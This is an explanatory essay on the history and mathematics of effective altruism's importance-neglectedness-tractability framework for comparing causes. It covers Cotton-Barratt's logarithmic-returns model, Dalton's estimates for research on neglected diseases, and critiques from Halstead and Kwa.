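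These exceptions cover much of what people ordinarily mean when they call a problem intractable. The argument holds for problems that could turn out to be anywhere from easy to extremely hard, but someone still has to decide which problems those are without help from the logarithm.

### Research on neglected diseases

Max Dalton, a research intern at the Global Priorities Project, was the first to apply the model in detail. He used it to value research on diseases of poor countries, where drug companies expect few sales. He measured the results in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Data on the harm from each disease came from a global study, and data on research funding came from an annual survey of funders.

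For the field as a whole, Dalton estimated that $1,000 of research would save 13.9 DALYs, with a 95% interval from 1.43 to 130. Giving What We Can's figure for its top charities was about 20. Some diseases looked much better than the average:

| Research on | DALYs saved per $1,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diarrhoeal diseases | 121 | 12 to 1,216 |
| Salmonella infections | 74 | 1.3 to 4,179 |
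| Ascariasis (a parasitic worm) | 63 | 6 to 703 |
| All neglected diseases | 13.9 | 1.43 to 130 |

The estimate for leprosy was 0.058, less than a thousandth of the estimate for diarrhoeal diseases. Even for diarrhoeal diseases, the interval extends below 20, so research on them was not clearly better than the top charities. The highest estimates in a list this uncertain are also likely to be too high, because chance errors help put them at the top. Dalton saw a strong case for more detailed study but not for an immediate change in priorities.

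The differences between Dalton's estimates for the diseases come almost entirely from scale and neglectedness. Salmonella infections cause about 0.44 DALYs a year for each dollar of annual research spending, compared with about 0.71 for diarrhoeal diseases. The first figure is about 60% of the second, and Dalton's estimate of the value of salmonella research is also about 60% of his estimate for diarrhoeal diseases. He used hardly any medical detail about how hard each vaccine would be to make, so his results can't show whether tractability varies as little as Cotton-Barratt expected.

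Dalton's most doubtful assumption was that new research, not existing treatment, would end each disease. If cheap drugs wiped out a disease ten years before a vaccine was ready, having the vaccine two years sooner would be worth almost nothing, but the model would count two full years of the disease's harm as prevented. The model also left out the research money that an earlier success would free, which Dalton thought might double the value. The study took him about two weeks and Cotton-Barratt half a week.

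### From one problem to a whole field

A donor who chooses a cause is usually choosing a field with many problems in it. Cotton-Barratt argued that such fields also tend to have logarithmic returns, and called this the law of logarithmic returns. The name had appeared earlier in a collection on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, as the title of the chapter *The Law of Logarithmic Returns* (2009).

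The logarithm describes the returns people should expect from a single problem before they know its difficulty, but it is supposed to describe the actual returns from a whole field. In *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt assumed that the problems in a field vary in difficulty by several factors of ten, that harder problems are no more or less valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery outweighs all the rest.

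A field might have ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each. Solving the first ten would take $10 million, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. If each group brought roughly the same benefit, each equal gain would take about ten times as much money as the one before.

In this example, researchers solve the easiest problems first. Cotton-Barratt found much the same pattern if they always choose the problem with the best ratio of benefit to cost. If they know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once, returns fall more slowly. He tested this case in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of total effort, the value of the next unit fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under the law. With 200 problems, the factor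 was 1.9. The gap arises because researchers concentrate their effort on the remaining problems when few are left. He doubted that this happens often, since research usually raises new questions, but he accepted that the law can break down near the beginning or end of a field.

As evidence, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, pointed to drug approvals, quality of life, the history of research and experience curves, which show how the cost of making a product falls as total output grows. Later work supports the claim that returns diminish, which is weaker than the claim that they diminish logarithmically. J. W. Scannell reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, though stricter rules for testing drugs could have caused part of the fall. Bloom,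 Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found research effort rising and research productivity falling sharply across many industries.

Giving What We Can's *How valuable is medical research?* (August 2014) was an early use of the law. It put the resources going into all medical research at $600 billion a year and the benefit at about 2 million years of healthy life for each year of research. An extra dollar moves the whole field forward a little, and this lead shrinks by 3% a year as spending grows by 3%, so the total benefit is about 33 times the first year's. The result was about $8,500 per year of healthy life, with a 90% interval from $2,000 to $36,000. That was good value by the standards of Britain's health service, which would pay about $50,000, but worse than the best direct aid. Dalton's average for neglected diseases works out at about $72 per healthy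 year. He used a different model and a slightly different measure of health, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that an average over a large field can hide large differences within it.

Open Philanthropy later treated the returns to its grants as logarithmic by default and cited Cotton-Barratt's model, according to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*. In 2021 it had used a curve with more slowly diminishing returns for GiveWell's grants. Doubling the money lowers the value of the next dollar by about 23% on that curve, compared with 50% on a logarithmic one.

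### From crowdedness to neglectedness

In December 2013, 80,000 Hours asked whether a cause was "uncrowded", and in May 2014 GiveWell was still calling the third criterion "crowdedness". In December 2014, Cotton-Barratt wrote that both groups judged causes by "their scale, their neglectedness, and their tractability", using his own names for two of the three factors. "Neglectedness" suits a formula better than "crowdedness" because a higher value makes a cause more attractive, as with the other two factors.

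Karnofsky had already called causes "neglected" in 2013, so Cotton-Barratt did not introduce the idea, and he may not have been the first to call the criterion "neglectedness". Open Philanthropy's 2015 spreadsheet still used the older name.

Both groups eventually changed their wording. 80,000 Hours credited Cotton-Barratt's work in particular when it revised its framework, according to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. A reader's comment there calls the result the "neglectedness-tractability-importance framework". A later Open Philanthropy criteria page also has "Neglectedness" as a heading. Its successor, Coefficient Giving, now writes of both "truly neglected" fields and "more crowded" ones.

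## Where the versions disagree, and how independent they were

By the end of 2014 there were two versions of the framework. GiveWell Labs and 80,000 Hours used three criteria to guide their judgement, while Cotton-Barratt multiplied three factors to get a number. The factors have similar names in both versions, but the versions disagree in several ways about how they work. The similar names also leave it unclear whether Cotton-Barratt derived his formula from the criteria or reached it independently, which would support them.

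### One origin or several

According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference page on effective altruism's main discussion site, Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 and Cotton-Barratt produced a quantitative version in late 2014. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) also names Karnofsky as the originator, but cites GiveWell's May 2014 post on US policy areas. That post is too late to be the origin, because 80,000 Hours had published the three criteria in December 2013, under names it took from GiveWell Labs. The EA Forum page adds that Karnofsky's thinking "evolved gradually", which fits the record better, since he had two criteria in May 2012, three questions in May 2013 and three defined criteria in May 2014.

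80,000 Hours described its version as very similar to GiveWell's and partly inspired by it. It also drew on its career conversations and on how Giving What We Can, CEA's strategy team and the Copenhagen Consensus chose what to support. Giving What We Can and CEA were sister organisations, so only the Copenhagen Consensus contributed a method from outside this circle. Its influence is clearest at the end of the checklist, where the user is asked to look for existing studies of costs and benefits.

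The Oxford groups also heard about GiveWell's approach directly. *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013) is the transcript of a phone call on 19 August 2013 between Karnofsky, Robert Wiblin of Giving What We Can, Beckstead, and the researchers Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano. Beckstead worked for both FHI and CEA, and Shulman was an FHI associate. Karnofsky went through the questions GiveWell Labs asked about each cause, which now included how tractable the problem was. He said crowdedness was in some ways his favourite question at the time, because it mattered a lot and was "a very answerable question". Four months later, 80,000 Hours thanked Beckstead, Shulman and Cotton-Barratt, among others, for comments on its framework.

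Cotton-Barratt took the match between his formula and the informal criteria as "some evidence for the robustness" of the criteria. Agreement between two people is much weaker evidence if one of them had already seen the other's answer. Cotton-Barratt had commented on the 80,000 Hours framework a year before he published his formula, so he almost certainly knew the three factors.

But there is good evidence that he was trying to do something else. When Grace interviewed him in March 2014, he was already working on how to value projects of unknown difficulty, such as nuclear fusion. The question came out of his work on the risks of unprecedented technologies. He praised GiveWell Labs for gathering information on many causes, but noted that it had not yet compared them and was keen to see how it would.

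The mathematics also suggests that he did not work backwards from the three criteria. When he allowed for other funders, his model produced a second term, the value of the money that an early solution would free for other uses. That term doesn't depend on how much good the solution would do, so, as he pointed out, it doesn't fit into a product of scale, neglectedness and tractability.

So Cotton-Barratt probably derived the formula independently, but he borrowed the labels. Once he had kB/z, he called k "tractability" because the informal framework already had a factor with that name. His k is different from what GiveWell had meant by the word, which was the chance of a political victory, and from what 80,000 Hours had meant, which was interventions with strong evidence behind them.

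Others comparing causes at the time estimated the ratio of benefits to costs directly. Grace lists the Washington State Institute for Public Policy, which did this for state policies, and Gordon Irlam's *Back of the Envelope Guide to Philanthropy*, which published rough calculations for many causes. GiveWell and Cotton-Barratt both broke the ratio into parts, and both relied on the economic idea of diminishing returns. Anyone who starts from that idea will ask how large the benefit is and how much other people have already spent. Their agreement is therefore reasonable evidence that the three factors are a natural way to divide up the value of an extra dollar, but weak evidence that GiveWell rated any particular cause correctly. Cotton-Barratt's comments on the 80,000 Hours draft and his first notes on the model would show how much he had borrowed.

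### A checklist or a product

Cotton-Barratt's 2014 formula covered only one-off problems. 80,000 Hours later adopted a more general version, which the EA Forum sets out as three ratios:

- Importance is the good done for each 1% of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that comes from one extra dollar or person.

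Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar or person. Suppose solving 1% of a problem does 10,000 units of good, and 1% more resources solves 0.1% of the problem. If the field has $10 million, another $1 million is a 10% increase, which solves 1% of the problem and does 10,000 units of good. If the field has $100 million, the same $1 million is a 1% increase and does 1,000 units of good.

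The EA Forum dates these ratios to late 2014 and cites Cotton-Barratt's December essay, but the essay doesn't contain them. They appear in his 2016 talk, *Prospecting for Gold*, which MacAskill and colleagues cite as the source of the ratios. 80,000 Hours also acknowledged his help when it redefined solvability, its name for tractability, as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. He very probably devised the ratios, sometime between the essay and the talk.

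The EA Forum's date is close, however, because the older formula implies the ratio for tractability. In that formula, k measures how much the chance of success rises for a given proportional increase in total spending. With Cotton-Barratt's figures for fusion, k is about 0.11, so 1% more total spending would raise the chance of success by about 0.11 percentage points.

In the talk, Cotton-Barratt called the split into three factors "mathematically trivial", since he had only multiplied and divided by the same quantities. He thought it was useful because the parts are easier to interpret and measure, and it stops people from using the same words for different things. People still have to choose a measure of progress. If bednets protect 10% of the people who need them, 1% more nets protect another 0.1% of those people. Progress is 1% for someone who counts nets and 0.1% for someone who counts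 the share of the problem solved. Either measure works, as long as importance uses the same one.

Multiplying can change which causes look good. GiveWell had looked for causes that stood out on one criterion, but when the criteria are multiplied, a score near zero on one cancels out high scores on the other two. Cotton-Barratt gave the example of spending an hour to help a bee, which is neglected and fairly easy but solves only a tiny problem. Multiplying also requires numbers, whereas a checklist can use words. In Open Philanthropy's 2015 spreadsheet, for example, labour mobility appeared to have low tractability. Whether it was a good cause depends on whether "low" meant a tenth of the usual tractability or a thousandth.

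Karnofsky doubted that such numbers would deserve much trust. In the August 2013 call, he said a rough calculation about the distant future was very unlikely to make him drop a promising, uncrowded cause for another. He had seen how much GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates changed once its staff learned the details.

Open Philanthropy continued to treat the criteria as aids to judgement. According to Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic cause prioritization*, it used them as proxies for cost-effectiveness where a direct estimate would be too difficult or error-prone. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* describes the framework as an equation that very few people try to solve.

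80,000 Hours scored each factor on a scale where two points stood for a factor of ten, so adding the scores was equivalent to multiplying the factors. But it was reasonably confident in a ranking only if two problems differed by at least four points, a hundredfold difference. It also didn't believe its scores' implication that some problems were 10,000 times better to work on than others.

Both camps therefore use the factors to estimate the good done per dollar, but they disagree about how much to trust an estimate made by multiplying three rough guesses. A funder could test this by ranking the same causes by each camp's method and checking years later which ranking better predicted the results of its grants.

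### Does neglectedness add information?

The criticisms listed by the EA Forum include one from October 2019 by John Halstead of Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving. Halstead argued that anyone who knows how much progress a dollar buys doesn't need to know how neglected the problem is. In the example above, a donor who knows that $1 million would solve 0.1% of the problem, and that each 1% is worth 10,000 units, can work out that the gift is worth 1,000 units without knowing that the field already has $100 million.

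He pointed to cases where people had done without it. By one estimate, a $20 billion system to detect and deflect asteroids would cost $2.50 per life saved. A donor can compare that figure with a health charity's without knowing what the world spends on asteroids.

One reader replied that people can often estimate the parts more easily than the whole. For example, it is hard to say what share of a large research problem another $1,000 would solve, but it may be easier to guess what would happen if the field doubled in size and then look up the field's size. People can also check whether each part looks sensible. Someone responded in the same discussion that guessing the effect of enlarging the field also requires some idea of what the whole solution would cost.

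Halstead's arithmetic is correct, but the reply is right that donors almost never know how much progress another dollar would buy. They can often find out how much is already being spent, as with research on cancer and tuberculosis. Halstead himself still used neglectedness. He suggested ranking problems by their importance relative to current spending, and then asking whether political opposition or other obstacles were serious enough to change the order.

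This use of budgets depends on diminishing returns. Suppose instead returns are linear, so every $1 million solves another 0.1% of the problem, however much people have already spent. In a field with $10 million, a 1% increase is $100,000 and solves 0.01% of the problem. In a field with $100 million, a 1% increase is $1 million and solves 0.1%. Tractability, as the ratios define it, is ten times higher in the larger field, and neglectedness is ten times lower. These differences cancel out, so the next $1 million does the same good in both. The product is still correct, but a donor who saw only the budgets would wrongly prefer the smaller field.

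With logarithmic returns, tractability stays the same as a field grows, and neglectedness alone captures the falling value of the next dollar. MacAskill and colleagues therefore thought that the ratios made most intuitive sense when returns were logarithmic. They called the definitions "perfectly sensible" but offered an alternative for other cases, with two factors in place of tractability and neglectedness:

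- Tractability becomes the average progress per dollar over the whole problem, which is the full solution divided by its total cost.
- Leverage is the progress that the next dollar brings, divided by that average.

If solving the whole problem would cost $1 billion, each $1 million solves 0.1% of it on average. If the next $1 million would solve 0.5%, five times the average, leverage is five. When returns are linear, leverage is always one, because the next dollar does as much as any other. When returns diminish, leverage falls as people take the easiest opportunities. A field that already has plenty of money can still have high leverage if good opportunities remain.

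Leverage is closer than neglectedness to what donors want to know, but it is much harder to measure. It requires an estimate of the total cost of solving the problem. Cotton-Barratt thought that for many research problems nobody could estimate this even to within a factor of ten. Leverage also requires an estimate of what the next dollar would achieve, and someone who knows that can skip the other steps. Halstead's objection is therefore stronger against leverage than against neglectedness.

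The budget also depends on where people draw the boundaries of a problem. One critic imagined a poor person who receives no aid. If helping that person counts as a separate cause, the cause has no money and its neglectedness is infinite, although helping this person does no more good than helping anyone else in the same position. The formula fails when spending is zero, and it can't be a good guide below some level of spending either.

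Evidence on returns would help most to settle this. If similar grants achieved more in fields with small budgets than in fields with large ones, after adjusting for the importance of the problems, neglectedness would be a useful guide even to someone who knew little else.

### How much each factor should count

The factors have equal weight in the formula, since doubling any of them doubles the result. A factor can still matter more in practice if it varies more between causes or if people can estimate it more reliably.

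Cotton-Barratt argued that tractability may matter less because it varies less between problems, since difficulty enters his formula only through a logarithm. In May 2022 Thomas Kwa made a similar argument for the later definition of tractability. He began with a typical problem that has a 10% chance of being solved if resources double. With logarithmic returns, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach the same chance. Kwa thought that most solvable problems were easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable than the typical one would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and such opportunities are rare.

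Most problems should therefore fall within a hundredfold range of tractability. 80,000 Hours' scoring tables allowed a 10,000-fold range in tractability, a million-fold range in neglectedness and a 100-million-fold range in scale. If Kwa is right, someone who defends a cause 300 times smaller than another by calling it 100 times more tractable is making a very strong claim.

A hundredfold range is still large enough that tractability alone could decide between two causes that tie on the other factors, because 80,000 Hours required a difference of that size before it was reasonably confident in a ranking. Kwa also made exceptions for problems that may be impossible, problems where returns are not logarithmic, and problems that nobody knows how to attack, such as teleportation. His argument doesn't independently confirm Cotton-Barratt's, because Kwa took the assumption of logarithmic returns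 from Cotton-Barratt.

Readers of Kwa's argument gave two examples where that assumption fails. When COVID-19 emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine. Raising the total from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because vaccinating billions of people costs far more, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. Another reader had studied adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organisation to fund, so the neglect itself made progress difficult. A donor who looks for large, neglected problems and ignores tractability will tend to pick causes like this one, as GiveWell found with labour mobility.

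Over the past decade, Coefficient Giving has come to place significantly more weight on importance relative to the other factors, and somewhat less on tractability. It still prefers neglected causes but doesn't require neglectedness, because its staff have found good opportunities in crowded fields. It also holds off on some areas if it can't find the right person to lead the work, a requirement outside all three factors.

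Coefficient Giving's reason for giving tractability less weight differs from Cotton-Barratt's. It has found tractability hard to predict over several years, since a cause that looks hopeless in year two may look promising in year five. Its example is its early support for the campaign to build more housing in American cities, which has since won major changes in New York and California. This unpredictability is a sound reason to trust tractability ratings less, but one success is weak evidence for backing causes that look intractable, because a fair test would also count the causes that looked hopeless and stayed that way.

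Its main example of the framework in use is a fund against lead poisoning it launched in 2024. Lead kills more than 1.5 million people a year, and philanthropists had been spending only about $10 million to $15 million a year on the problem. There were also proven ways to reduce exposure. After authorities in Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, a study found that blood lead levels had fallen by about 30%. The fund spent $42 million in its first year. Lead did well on all three criteria, so it would have been a good choice under almost any weighting.

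Importance varies so widely that even a poor estimate can separate a huge problem from a modest one. This is a better argument for giving it extra weight than reliability, which alone would not explain the weighting. Cotton-Barratt thought that neglectedness was the easiest factor to estimate, scale was harder and more speculative, and difficulty involved the most guesswork. Karnofsky had liked crowdedness in 2013 because it was easier to estimate.

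Coefficient Giving has investigated hundreds of causes since 2012, so it could compare its early ratings with what its grants later achieved. The 2015 spreadsheet would be little help for tractability, because most causes in it had the same tractability rating.
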